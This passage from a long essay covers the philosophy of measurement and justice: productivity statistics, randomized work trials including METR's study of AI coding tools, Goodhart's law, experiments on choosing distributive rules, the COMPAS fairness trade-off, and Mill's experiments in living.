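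Statisticians face the same problem when the quality of a single product changes. If an airline charges more for a seat with extra leg room, the draft treats the seat as a better product, so selling more of these seats counts as more output. If two passengers pay different fares for identical seats, only the price differs. Somebody has to judge which differences matter to passengers, such as whether a ticket bought the night before a flight is the same product as one bought a month earlier.

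### What prices represent

According to the draft, relative prices in a market should reflect both what goods cost to make and how useful they are to buyers. Using prices involves no value judgement if the question is about money. A factory owner who wants to know whether the new method will bring in more revenue has to use the prices her customers pay, whatever she thinks of the products.

Calling a factory more productive becomes a value judgement when someone concludes that it is now doing more for people. Suppose it makes 20 more bottles of perfume and 30 fewer tins of infant formula, and a bottle costs three times as much as a tin because some of the town's residents have become very rich. At those prices, the lost formula counts for half as much as the extra perfume. Parents who can't afford another tin do nothing to raise its price, however badly their baby needs it. An economist might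 reply that prices at least show what people will give up for a thing, and that the alternative is to let an official decide how much perfume and formula are worth. That may be a good reason to use prices, but it depends on a view about who should decide what matters.

Prices also affect how labour input is measured. A simple total of hours counts an hour of a surgeon's work the same as an hour of a porter's. Statisticians can instead weight hours by skill, with pay as a proxy. By that measure, a hospital that replaces a porter with a surgeon increases its labour input.

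### Who and what is left out

When a supermarket has its customers scan their own shopping, it sells the same groceries with fewer hours of paid work. Its labour productivity rises because the measure doesn't count the customers' time. A dye works that stops cleaning its waste water can also save hours, while the pollution harms people who fish downstream.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a measure called environmentally adjusted multifactor productivity, which counts natural capital as an input alongside labour and produced capital. If a country grows by using up its minerals faster, conventional figures may count the growth as a productivity gain, while the adjusted figures attribute at least part of it to the minerals.

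Productivity statistics leave unpaid care out of both output and hours. National accountants count a family that owns its home as producing a housing service for itself, valued at the rent a tenant would pay. But the main accounts leave out the cooking and childcare that a father does in that home. A draft chapter from the United Nations lists unpaid household service work among the subjects that researchers have covered by adapting the accounts. If two neighbours began paying each other to mind their children, measured output and hours would both go up, even if the children got the same care.

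### How official statistics fix a meaning

Governments need comparable figures, so they follow a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted the current edition, the 2025 SNA. UN SIAP's *Introduction to the 2025 System of National Accounts (2025 SNA)* (2026) describes it as the internationally recognised standard for measuring economic activity and notes that it keeps the basic theory of the 2008 edition. The IMF encourages countries to implement it by 2029 or 2030.

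Productivity is especially hard to measure in public services because most have no market price. Accountants value a state school's output at what the school cost to run, but this does not measure how much more or less it produced than last year. For collective services such as defence, the United Nations draft allows an "input method", which takes the change in output to be the change in inputs. Suppose a coastguard learns to patrol the same coast equally well with 10 percent less of everything, including staff time, boats and fuel. By the input method, its output has fallen by 10 percent and its productivity has not changed. This method can never show a gain in productivity, however well the service is run.

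For health and education, the draft recommends counting the services instead, and it distinguishes inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes, which people often confuse. In a hospital, the inputs include staff time, drugs and electricity, and an activity might be a heart operation. The output is the benefit of that care to the patient, and the outcome is the patient's health, which also depends on whether he gives up smoking. Statisticians are supposed to measure output. If they counted only activities, a hospital could raise its measured productivity by performing useless operations, and if they used outcomes, it would get credit for better housing and cleaner air.

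Statisticians usually have to settle for measuring output by something they can count, such as patients discharged after each type of treatment, weighted by average cost. Suppose a cheap pill replaces an expensive operation and cures people just as well. If the two count as separate services, measured output falls because the pill has a lower weight. If statisticians group them as treatments for one disease, it need not fall. Schools present a similar difficulty. The draft suggests measuring teaching by the hours that pupils receive, so a teacher whose class grows from 20 to 30 counts as 50 percent more productive unless somebody adjusts for quality. Parents might disagree about how large that adjustment should be, or even about what a lesson should achieve.

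Committees write the rules. One version of the chapter told statisticians to test new indicators of public services "for a substantial period of time" and suggested keeping the input method until the results were satisfactory. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records a decision to replace this with a shorter recommendation, which calls for expert testing and a full assessment of the effects but omits the long trial and the fallback. A country that leaves the input method sooner will stop reporting zero productivity growth sooner. Britain revised its method for education in 2025, as *Improvements to the volume output of education in the National Accounts* (2025) announced. Such a revision can change the recorded output of past years, even though the teaching in those years stays the same.

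When an authority adopts a definition, readers know what the word means in official tables, ministers find it harder to pick whichever method flatters the government, and people can compare countries. Even this is voluntary, since the system "does not have the power of law", as the United Nations' *Consolidated List of Recommendations* states. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statisticians Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics papers* (2025) show that British advisers accept departures from the international manuals when the departures make comparison with similar economies easier.

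But adoption can't settle whether the definition is a good one. If it could, critics of a current rule would be contradicting themselves, and the statisticians who rewrote the 2008 edition would have had nothing to argue about. Their reasons for changing it, such as the growth of digital services and the depletion of natural resources, concern what an account of production ought to include. The new edition, for instance, names growth in net domestic product as the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, to be used alongside the more familiar gross figure, according to a United Nations working group's report to the Statistical Commission. The net figure subtracts the wearing out of buildings and machines. The drafters also tried to limit what readers would infer from their numbers. One amendment proposed in the United Nations consultation states that gross domestic product "cannot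 and should not be considered a direct measure of well-being".

### Two trials of working from home

An experimenter studying one workplace can avoid many of these difficulties, because the workers often make one product. *Does Working from Home Work?*, by Bloom, Liang and colleagues, describes a trial that the Chinese travel agency Ctrip began in its Shanghai call centre in December 2010. James Liang was Ctrip's co-founder and chairman. Of 994 employees, 503 volunteered to work from home and 249 of those qualified. A public lottery assigned those with even-numbered birthdays to work from home four days a week and kept the rest in the office. For nine months both groups worked the same shifts, took calls from the same central queue and used the same equipment.

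Order takers who worked at home answered 13 percent more calls a week. Most of the increase came from spending more time on the phone, because they took shorter breaks and fewer sick days. They handled only 3.3 percent more calls per minute, which they attributed to the quiet. The firm also needed less office space, and Bloom and colleagues calculated that its total factor productivity rose by 20 to 30 percent.

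Another possible denominator is all the time an employee gives up for the job. The average commute was about 80 minutes a day, so an office worker on a 40-hour week gave up nearly 47 hours, and someone who commuted only once a week gave up just over 41.

| Output divided by | Change with home working |
| --- | --- |
| Minutes on the phone | up 3.3% |
| Scheduled shift hours | up 13% |
| Shift hours plus commuting | up roughly 28% |
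| All the firm's inputs | up 20 to 30% |

Bloom and colleagues chose their words with some care, calling the 13 percent an increase in performance, calls per minute a measure of labour productivity, and time on the phone a measure of labour supply. They also checked whether quality had fallen among the home workers. The share of calls that led to an order did not change, and neither did the scores that outside monitors gave to a random 1 percent of calls.

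The data could not show whether all the extra work was an improvement. The most common explanation for the fall in sick days was that people worked at home when they were too ill to go to the office. A manager may regard this as time saved, while a doctor may think they should have been resting. Many also found working at home lonely. When the trial ended and employees could choose, about half the home workers went back to the office. Those who had done relatively badly at home were especially likely to return, so the performance gain from home working rose to 22 percent.

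Ten years later the company, by then called Trip.com, tried a hybrid schedule. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) describes the trial, which involved 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance. For six months, those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays. About 4.8 percent of them quit, compared with 7.2 percent of the others. The two groups received similar performance grades and promotions over the next two years, and the engineers in both groups wrote similar amounts of code.

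A finance team has no equivalent of a completed call, so the main outcome was a grade based on assessments by managers, colleagues and sometimes customers. Such a grade may be a good guide to someone's work, and people took it seriously because pay depended on it, but it reflects the assessors' opinions of what good work is. The trial could show that hybrid workers were rated as highly as others, but Stanford University (2024) announced that they were "just as productive". The same announcement gave Trip.com's estimate that lower staff turnover had saved it millions of dollars. If recruiting and training replacements counts as an input, the firm's productivity had gone up by a broader measure.

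Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to reduce their own productivity by 2.6 percent on average, and afterwards they put the effect at +1.0 percent. But across all employees, those who had stayed in the office revised their opinions about as much as those who had worked from home, so the change is poor evidence of how working from home affected output.

### Developers who thought they were faster

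METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared programmers' beliefs about their productivity with the time they took to complete tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the study of 16 experienced programmers who already worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, that took two hours on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI tools.

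| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Developers beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers afterwards | 20% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Times recorded for each task | 19% more |

The developers also reported the recorded times themselves, but did so task by task. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of the tools.

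Several earlier studies had found that AI increased the number of lines of code or of proposed changes. But a programmer with an AI tool may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three. Becker and colleagues therefore had developers describe each task before the coin toss, so that padding could not count as extra output. For every hour that developers had expected a task to take, they wrote 47 percent more lines when they could use AI. An experimenter who had chosen lines per hour as the outcome would probably have reported a gain from the same work.

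The trial measured time, not effort. Some developers said the work felt easier with AI. Someone who thinks of labour as what the worker gives up might accept the 19 percent slowdown and still doubt that productivity fell.

The finding applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. People from the original group now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though the margins of error for both figures included no change. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also reported that AI changed the quality of the finished work or the kind of task they attempted, so the hours saved no longer came just from making the same product faster. In a survey that METR (2026) published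 in May, the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of the work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Self-reports like these had misled people a year earlier, but the respondents evidently distinguished between speed and value.

### When the measure becomes a target

Ctrip's call handlers and METR's developers had little reason to distort the numbers, but employees whose jobs depend on a figure often do. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The term "Goodhart's law" now applies to any indicator that stops being a good guide when someone sets a target for it. Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind the check on questionnaires that uses several traits and methods, hoped for a society that would test its policies by experiment.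 But he also argued, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

The American bank Wells Fargo, for example, judged branch employees largely by how many accounts and cards they sold, and managers pressed them to meet ambitious quotas. In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that employees had opened many accounts without customers' permission. The bank's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers might not have authorised. As Goodhart's law would predict, the sales figures were no longer a good measure of how well the bank served its customers. The quotas had also changed the work, because employees spent part of their day moving customers'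 money into accounts that nobody wanted. Anyone who calls the sales figures misleading must have some idea of what they were supposed to measure, and the same is true of the happiness scores that rose because bonuses depended on them.

Targets don't always have this effect. Ctrip paid its staff partly by the number of calls and orders they handled, but it cut the bonus if their quality scores fell too low, and Bloom and colleagues found no decline in quality among those working from home. A firm can tie pay to quality more easily when it can check a sample of the work and people agree on what counts as bad work.

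### As neutral as speed?

Productivity may be neutral within a narrow task such as typing, where people who disagree about almost everything else can agree on who is faster. Ctrip's order takers at home and in the office answered calls from the same queue and turned them into bookings at the same rate. A trade unionist and a finance director should therefore both accept that those at home handled calls 3.3 percent faster. Someone had to choose to count calls, but that choice did not affect the result.

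This defence works when the product stays the same. It fits METR's first trial quite well, but it fits the second less well because AI was by then changing which tasks people took on. It also works for any change that increases every product without using more of any input, since productivity would then rise at any set of positive prices. It does not work for the factory that makes more perfume and less infant formula, and a national economy is more like that factory than like a typing test.

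Accurate findings about productivity can also affect people in ways researchers never intended. Alexandrova warns that a scientist who announces that happy workers are more productive must be prepared for employers to use the research to identify miserable people and dismiss them. An employer cannot work out from a ratio of output to hours whether that would be fair, or how to share any gain. Home working saved Ctrip about $2,000 a year per home worker. Those employees' pay rose by nearly 10 percent because they earned larger bonuses for handling more calls, and the company kept what it saved on offices.

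## Can experiments show which distribution or decision is just?

Ctrip's managers knew fairly well how much home working had saved, but they could not learn from their trial how much of the saving they owed to the staff. Asking the staff would not have settled it, because people tend to think a rule is fair when they benefit from it. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) tried to remove this bias by having small groups choose a rule for sharing income before anyone knew their own place under it. Philosophers had disagreed about fair shares for over two thousand years. Frohlich and Oppenheimer blamed this on philosophers' reliance on introspection and believed that experiments could do better.

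### Choosing a rule before knowing one's place

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls had already used choice under ignorance as a thought experiment. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people agreeing on the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where no one knows their own talents, tastes or social position. Someone who might be a surgeon or a cleaner has no reason to favour surgeons. Harsanyi concluded that such people would maximise the group's total welfare, while Rawls concluded that they would make the worst-off as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer suspected that each man had assumed the choosers shared his own preferences. They quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who complained that Rawls's choosers were "replicas of Rawls himself".

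In the experiments, five students at a time read about four rules, ranked them, and took a test to show they understood them. The booklet included a practice problem with four possible distributions of yearly household income. The averages below assume that every income class is the same size.

| Distribution | Poorest class | Second class | Third class | Fourth class | Richest class | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
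| A | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| B | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| C | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| D | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Each rule can pick out a different distribution:

- Maximising the average, which stood for Harsanyi's view, selects A.
- Maximising the lowest income, which stood for Rawls's, selects D.
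- Maximising the average after guaranteeing everyone a floor of, say, $14,000 selects C.
- Maximising the average while keeping the gap between top and bottom to, say, $15,000 selects B.

Moving from C to D gives the poorest class $1,000 more and costs the richest $10,000.

In the basic version, the students practised by choosing a rule in four such problems. After each choice they drew a slip from a bag, which assigned them to an income class, and they earned $1 for every $10,000 of that class's income. Then the five had to choose a rule together, and they could propose rules of their own. They usually talked for about 25 minutes, and a rule won only if all five supported it in a secret ballot. If they agreed, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted the rule and assigned each student to a class at random. If they did not, the experimenters picked any distribution at random. A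 student could win at most about $40 at this stage.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer report 98 sessions at four universities in the United States, Canada and Poland. In 83 of them the group had to agree unanimously, and 76 did. All seven failures occurred in Poland, where the organisers had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes and gave them no second chance. Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 78 percent chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a floor. Ten chose to maximise the average with no floor, and only one chose the difference principle.

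Three Polish researchers replicated the experiment in Poland while the country was under communist rule. Nine of the 12 groups that reached a decision there chose a floor, much as in North America. But their floors averaged nearly $20,000, compared with averages of about $10,300 to $11,300 at the three North American universities. At all the sites, groups whose members favoured redistribution in general tended to set higher floors.

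The students' discussions suggest why the floor was popular. One wanted to be rich but said, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Others worried that a high floor would leave nobody with a reason to work. A floor let the students provide for the poor without limiting what anyone could earn, and they could bargain over its size.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the set-up by widening the spread of incomes, giving students $40 and having them share out losses from it, and, in one version, removing every mention of justice. None of these changes made a significant difference to the size of the floor, but each comparison had only three to seven groups on each side, so it could have detected only a large effect.

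How much the ignorance contributed is less clear. After reading only a short description of the rules, 57 percent of the students ranked the floor with a maximised average first, and 70 percent did after the group decision. The rankings hardly moved in sessions where the experimenters imposed this rule without discussion, so the discussion probably changed some minds, but most students liked the rule from the start. The unanimous votes also hid some disagreement, since every member privately ranked the winning rule first in only 20 of the 76 groups.

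### How much this counts against Rawls

Rawls's theory would have been wrong 80 times out of 81 as a prediction of what students would choose in an afternoon. But the choosers he imagined differ from the students in several ways. They don't know their own abilities or their ideas of a good life, whereas the students knew both and were unaware only of their income class. They also choose once, for their whole lives and their descendants' lives. They divide what Rawls called primary social goods, which include rights, liberties and opportunities as well as money.

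The size of the stakes matters most to Rawls's argument. Teng, Wang and Yang describe a reading of Rawls in which people behind the veil of ignorance look after the worst-off because losing primary goods would harm them so much. At a payment rate of $1 for every $10,000, the poorest class in the practice problem would have earned at most $2 less than the richest.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that nobody can produce a perfect vacuum either, yet physicists test theories of motion in imperfect ones. As conditions get closer to the ideal, a good theory's predictions should become more accurate. This is a fair standard, but to apply it we need to know that laboratory conditions are getting closer to the ideal. Raising the stakes to $40 makes the experiment only very slightly more like choosing the terms of one's whole life. The results therefore undermine the claim that anyone who doesn't know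 their place will choose the difference principle, but they are much weaker evidence about the people Rawls described.

Suppose the laboratory were a good approximation. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's argument would still need two premises:

1. Any rule that people would unanimously accept under ideal conditions of impartiality is a valid principle of justice.
2. Under conditions close to these, people accept a guaranteed floor with a maximised average.

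The experiments are evidence only for the second premise. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take the first from the tradition of Harsanyi and Rawls, and their experiments could not have refuted it.

There are reasons to doubt that such experiments show what is just. Hare compared choosing an income floor with insuring one's house, which people do because losing it would be a calamity. But people buy insurance to protect themselves, and it takes an argument to show that a prudent choice made in ignorance is also a just one. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people are entitled to what they have fairly earned. On that view, a procedure that hides who earned what hides information that justice depends on, and repeating the experiment would not answer the objection.

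### Luck and merit

Other researchers put back the information that the veil removes by telling participants how one person came to have more than another, then asking whether to even things out. The largest such study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, involved more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to AlphaGalileo's summary, *Luck or merit?*, the participants made decisions about bonuses for real workers on an online platform. To compare reactions, the researchers randomly varied whether a worker had come out ahead through better performance or a lottery.

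Suppose 70 percent of one group leave a gap alone when performance produced it, and 30 percent of another group leave it alone when a lottery did. If people were assigned to the groups at random, at least 40 percent of the population must think performance justifies a gap that luck does not. Researchers call this view meritocratic. They call people who accept both gaps libertarians and people who accept neither egalitarians.

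*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the source of an inequality affected people's decisions much more than the cost of reducing it. Views differed between countries mainly on inequality caused by luck. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, but most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck. The review *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) adds that richer people tend to be more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country.

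Frohlich and Oppenheimer had suggested that human nature might be consistent enough for people to agree on fair shares, though they admitted they could not vouch for cultures they had not sampled. The larger study addressed a different question, so it does not contradict their result. But it supports their caution, because a researcher who had tested only Europeans might have reported that people everywhere reject unearned advantage.

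It also separates two disagreements that people often confuse. Two voters may both think that only performance justifies a gap, yet disagree about taxing the rich because one thinks most fortunes come from work and the other thinks they come from luck. Economists can investigate which of them is right. Almås and colleagues found that people worldwide believe luck plays a bigger part than merit in producing inequality, and that such beliefs help explain their attitudes to policy. But two voters may also agree completely about how a lottery winner got the money and still disagree about whether the winner should keep it. Counting the people on each side would show which view is more popular, but philosophers dispute whether it would show anything about justice.

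### Does popular opinion decide what is just?

The political philosopher David Miller thinks a theory of justice has to be tested against what people believe after they have thought it through. In *Doing Political Philosophy*, he describes the alternative as a philosopher who decides what justice is from her own intuitions and finds that her colleagues have reached different conclusions. Philosophers are also unrepresentative, since 80 percent of American philosophers called themselves liberal in 1999, compared with 18 percent of the public. Philosophers may also adjust their intuitions to suit their theories. Few of them give desert as much importance as most people do, perhaps because they have already decided that nobody is responsible for their actions in the way desert requires.

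Miller uses evidence much as a scientist would. He began with the hypothesis that the right principle depends on how people are related. For example, those who cooperate only for mutual advantage should receive what they deserve, while members of a close-knit group should receive what they need. In experiments, people dividing rewards among others favoured the better performers, but leaned towards equal shares more than he had expected. He therefore distinguished equality as a default from equality as a principle. Two acquaintances may split a restaurant bill equally to avoid working out who owes what, while a couple may do so because they regard themselves as equals.

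The evidence improved Miller's account of how people think about justice, but it doesn't show that people are right. *Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues, 2018) uses a distinction from the political theorist Adam Swift. Popular opinion might be evidence of what is just, as a witness's statement is evidence about a robbery but doesn't change what happened. Or it might make things just, as a majority of votes makes someone president. Swift denies that opinion can make things just. Alice Baderin reads Miller as holding that it can, provided it is first corrected for mistakes and bias.

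G. A. Cohen went further than Swift, arguing that no fact of any kind lies at the foundation of justice. His argument, applied to the laboratory groups, runs like this:

1. Someone says that society should guarantee a floor because people who don't know their place would choose one.
2. This fact supports the floor only if society ought to follow the rules that such people would choose.
3. But that is another principle. If it also depends on a fact, we can ask why that fact matters, and the answer will be a further principle.
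4. Nobody can go on giving such answers for ever, so the series must end in a principle that does not depend on any fact.

In a passage quoted in Brennan's *Feasibility in Optimizing Ethics*, Cohen says that justice competes with other values and that facts help us decide how much of each to pursue. If a just arrangement would be ruinously expensive, we may have good reason not to adopt it, but it would still be just. Miller objects that political philosophy should give people reasons to act, and that telling someone to jump twenty feet in the air gives them no reason to do anything. He does not count a principle that people could never live by as a principle of political philosophy.

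Slavery is a hard test for both sides. If a poll in a slave-owning country found that 80 percent of people called slavery just, including many who owned no slaves and never expected to, Cohen could immediately say they were wrong. He held that slavery is equally unjust everywhere, though he would blame an ancient Egyptian slaveholder less than a modern one.

Miller does not have to accept the poll either. He would discount answers that come from self-interest or false beliefs, such as the belief that slaves cannot run their own lives. Then he would look for the general principles behind the remaining answers. If most of these people also think workers deserve what they earn, slavery violates their own principle.

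Baderin doubts that people base their verdicts on principles. Psychologists have found that people who say incest is wrong because it does harm still call it wrong in a story where it harms nobody. Some participants in a British study opposed inheritance tax because it takes money that people have worked for. When someone pointed out that the heirs had not worked for it, these participants said families could be deserving too. Defenders of slavery might adjust their principle in the same way and decide that only free workers deserve what they earn.

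Miller replies that he is working out what people would believe if they were consistent, not just recording their opinions. This reply doesn't work for slavery, because a slave-owning society could become consistent either by freeing the slaves or by narrowing the principle. To say that it should free them, Miller needs a reason beyond the society's own opinions. He has written that a society which applies the wrong principle to a relationship is to that extent "radically unjust". Luke Ulas, another contributor to the exchange, points out that this seems to make the principle right whatever the society thinks.

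Even the practice of correcting opinions fits Swift's view better. Baderin borrows an example from the philosopher David Enoch, who observes that we keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to match the time. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, a dying battery could never make the watch wrong. Similarly, we have a reason to discount a slave owner's opinion as biased only if there is something his bias could make him wrong about.

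The case counts against the view that opinion makes things just, but it gives philosophers little reason to trust themselves instead, since Aristotle defended slavery too. Cohen's view gives the right verdict but doesn't explain how a philosopher living in that country would have discovered it. Opinions can still be evidence. In *Reflective Equilibrium* (2017), Baderin recommends consulting the public about particular cases, because their judgements are less likely than a philosopher's to be influenced by commitment to a principle. On this view, the judgements of the 65,000 people in the international study deserve some weight, especially as the participants were deciding about other people's money. But they disagree about luck, so some of them must be mistaken.

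### When two measures of fairness conflict

Two people may agree on every fact and each have a reasonable definition of fairness, yet find that no decision could satisfy both definitions. Suppose a court uses a test to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. It applies the test to two groups of 1,000 people and later learns their base rates: 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B reoffended. In each group, 80 percent of the people flagged reoffended, and the test had flagged 60 percent of those who reoffended.

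| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 375 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of these wrongly flagged | 15% | 3.75% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the test catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

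This isn't a fault in the test. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *c* the share of reoffenders whom the test catches, and *v* the share of flags that are correct. Then:

1. The test correctly flags a share *pc* of the whole group.
2. Correct flags are a share *v* of all flags, so the test flags *pc*/*v* of the group altogether.
3. Subtracting the correct flags leaves *pc*/*v* − *pc*, or *pc*(1 − *v*)/*v*, as the wrong ones.
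4. All the wrong flags fall on people who do not reoffend, who make up 1 − *p* of the group.

Dividing the third quantity by the fourth gives the rate of false alarms:

false alarm rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × *c*

The false alarm rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 3.75 percent, for group B. If *v* and *c* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must also differ, unless every flag is correct or the test catches nobody.

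The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017, after a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. The formula shows how both could be right about the numbers. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for tests that give a score instead of a flag.

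The court in the example can make the false alarm rates equal, but it has to give up something else.

| What the court makes equal | What remains unequal |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy of flags (80%) and reoffenders caught (60%) | False alarms are 15% in A and 3.75% in B |
| Reoffenders caught (60%) and false alarms (15%) | Flags are 80% accurate in A and 50% accurate in B |
| Accuracy of flags (80%) and false alarms (3.75%) | The test catches 15% of reoffenders in A and 60% in B |

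Under the last arrangement, the test would miss 425 of the 500 reoffenders in group A instead of 200. Part of the resulting harm would fall on those reoffenders' future victims, many of whom might also belong to group A.

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) defines fairness as giving the same prospects to people who are alike in the respects that ought to matter, whatever their other characteristics. Under this definition, the two sides disagree about which respects ought to matter. Someone who wants equal false alarm rates thinks it is what a defendant will actually do, so two people who will not reoffend should be equally likely to be flagged. Someone who wants equally accurate flags thinks it is what the court knows when it decides, so two people with the same flag should be equally likely to reoffend. Truong and colleagues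 state that their framework does not settle such choices.

Better data might remove the conflict in a particular case. Courts usually know about arrests, not crimes, and if the police watch one group more closely, the true base rates could differ less than the records suggest. If the true rates were equal, the court could have all three kinds of equality at once. If they differ, a larger or more careful study would only measure the conflict more exactly.

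### Whether people can live with a rule

A rule that sounds fair beforehand may become unpopular when people have to pay for it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested this by making some groups of students work after they had chosen a rule or had one imposed on them. In each of three rounds, the students corrected spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The experimenters paid them for each mistake they found, taxed those who earned more than the floor, and gave the money to those who earned less.

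In the groups that had chosen the floor for themselves, the best workers did not soon resent the tax, as Nozick's objection suggests they would, and the worst workers did not stop trying, as many economists would expect. If we include the groups on which the experimenters imposed the floor, 68 of 105 students ranked it first before the work began, and 66 did so at the end. Low earners who had taken part in the choice corrected more mistakes as the rounds went on, although many of them would have taken home the same amount anyway. Low earners who had the rule imposed on them corrected fewer.

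In an early trial run, one fast worker discovered that another student in the group had not found any mistakes. He put down his pencil and stared at the student. After about a minute, he saw that the student was trying hard but couldn't spell, and he went back to work.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that the groups with an imposed rule had no discussion, so the extra effort in the other groups may have come from talking together rather than from choosing. The session also lasted only an hour or two, and each group had only five people, who could see one another working in a way that taxpayers in a large country rarely can.

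Miller and Cohen would both want to know such findings before advising a government on whether to adopt a floor, but they would disagree about whether the findings bear on justice. Miller could treat the students' continued support as part of the case for calling the floor just, since he thinks a principle of justice must be one that people can accept and live by. For Cohen, what justice requires would be the same even if every student had stopped working.

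The firm that shortened the office week could run a similar experiment by asking its staff to choose a rule for sharing free days before telling them whether they would work in the office or the warehouse. It could then try the rule for six months and count the late orders it caused. Suppose the staff all chose equal hours and still supported them six months later, and the rule caused very few late orders. The director would have lost several of the best arguments for keeping the warehouse staff on 40 hours. But a director who thinks the office staff earned their free day could reply that a choice people made before they knew who had earned it does not entitle the warehouse staff to the same.

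## Can people learn what is good by trying out ways of living?

Some philosophers think that people can test their values by trying out ways of living, much as scientists test hypotheses. For example, a director who is sure that the office staff earned a free day that warehouse staff don't get might think differently after a winter of loading lorries in the warehouse, even if he already knew the hours and the injury figures.

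John Stuart Mill named the idea in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that because people are fallible, there should be "different experiments of living", and anyone should be free to prove the worth of a way of life in practice, as long as they don't injure others. He regarded custom as evidence of what earlier generations had learned, but thought their experience might have been too narrow, they might have misread it, or their conclusions might not suit someone with an unusual character. He expected only a few people's experiments to improve on established practice.

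### The test that Bentham's theory failed

Mill had been the subject of such an experiment. His father brought him up on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* explains that Bentham thought pleasures do not differ in quality and that it is arbitrary which objects give people pleasure. If so, a teacher should be able to train a child to take pleasure in whatever is most useful to everyone.

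Mill writes in his *Autobiography* that his father believed education should associate pleasure as strongly as possible with whatever benefits mankind, and pain with whatever harms it. From the age of 15, when he first read Bentham, Mill wanted to be "a reformer of the world". He felt certain of a happy life because he had tied his happiness to a distant goal that he could always move closer to but never fully reach.

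This worked for several years. Then, in the autumn of 1826, when he was 20 and in low spirits, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, and realised he would not. For months he went on working by force of habit but took no pleasure in reform or in anything else. He still believed that caring about other people was the surest source of happiness, but knowing this did not make him care. Then he read a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, in which a boy whose father has just died resolves to be everything to his family. Mill wept, and was relieved to find he could still feel something. He recovered gradually, with several relapses, and Wordsworth's poems helped him from 1828.

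Mill came to think that people become happy only by aiming at something else, such as the good of others or an art they pursue for its own sake. He also decided that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as their powers of analysis. He thought analysis had worn his own feelings away.

Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's breakdown as a real test of Bentham's theory of the good. Her standard, which Schliesser (2024) quotes in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, is that a theory of the good should give a person an understanding of herself that she finds compelling and that can explain and resolve her predicament. Bentham's theory failed this test because Mill broke down while living by it and could find no remedy in it.

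The test did not refute everything Bentham believed. Mill says he never wavered in his conviction that happiness is the end of life and the test of all rules of conduct, but he gave up a view of what happiness requires and how to pursue it.

A follower of Bentham could also blame Mill's teachers. Mill himself complained that they had relied on praise and blame, reward and punishment, which created associations too artificial to survive the analysis they had also taught him. Or he may have been ill. He describes his condition at the start as a "dull state of nerves" of a kind that everybody has occasionally, and there was no similar child raised on poetry to compare him with.

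### Changing the aim halfway through

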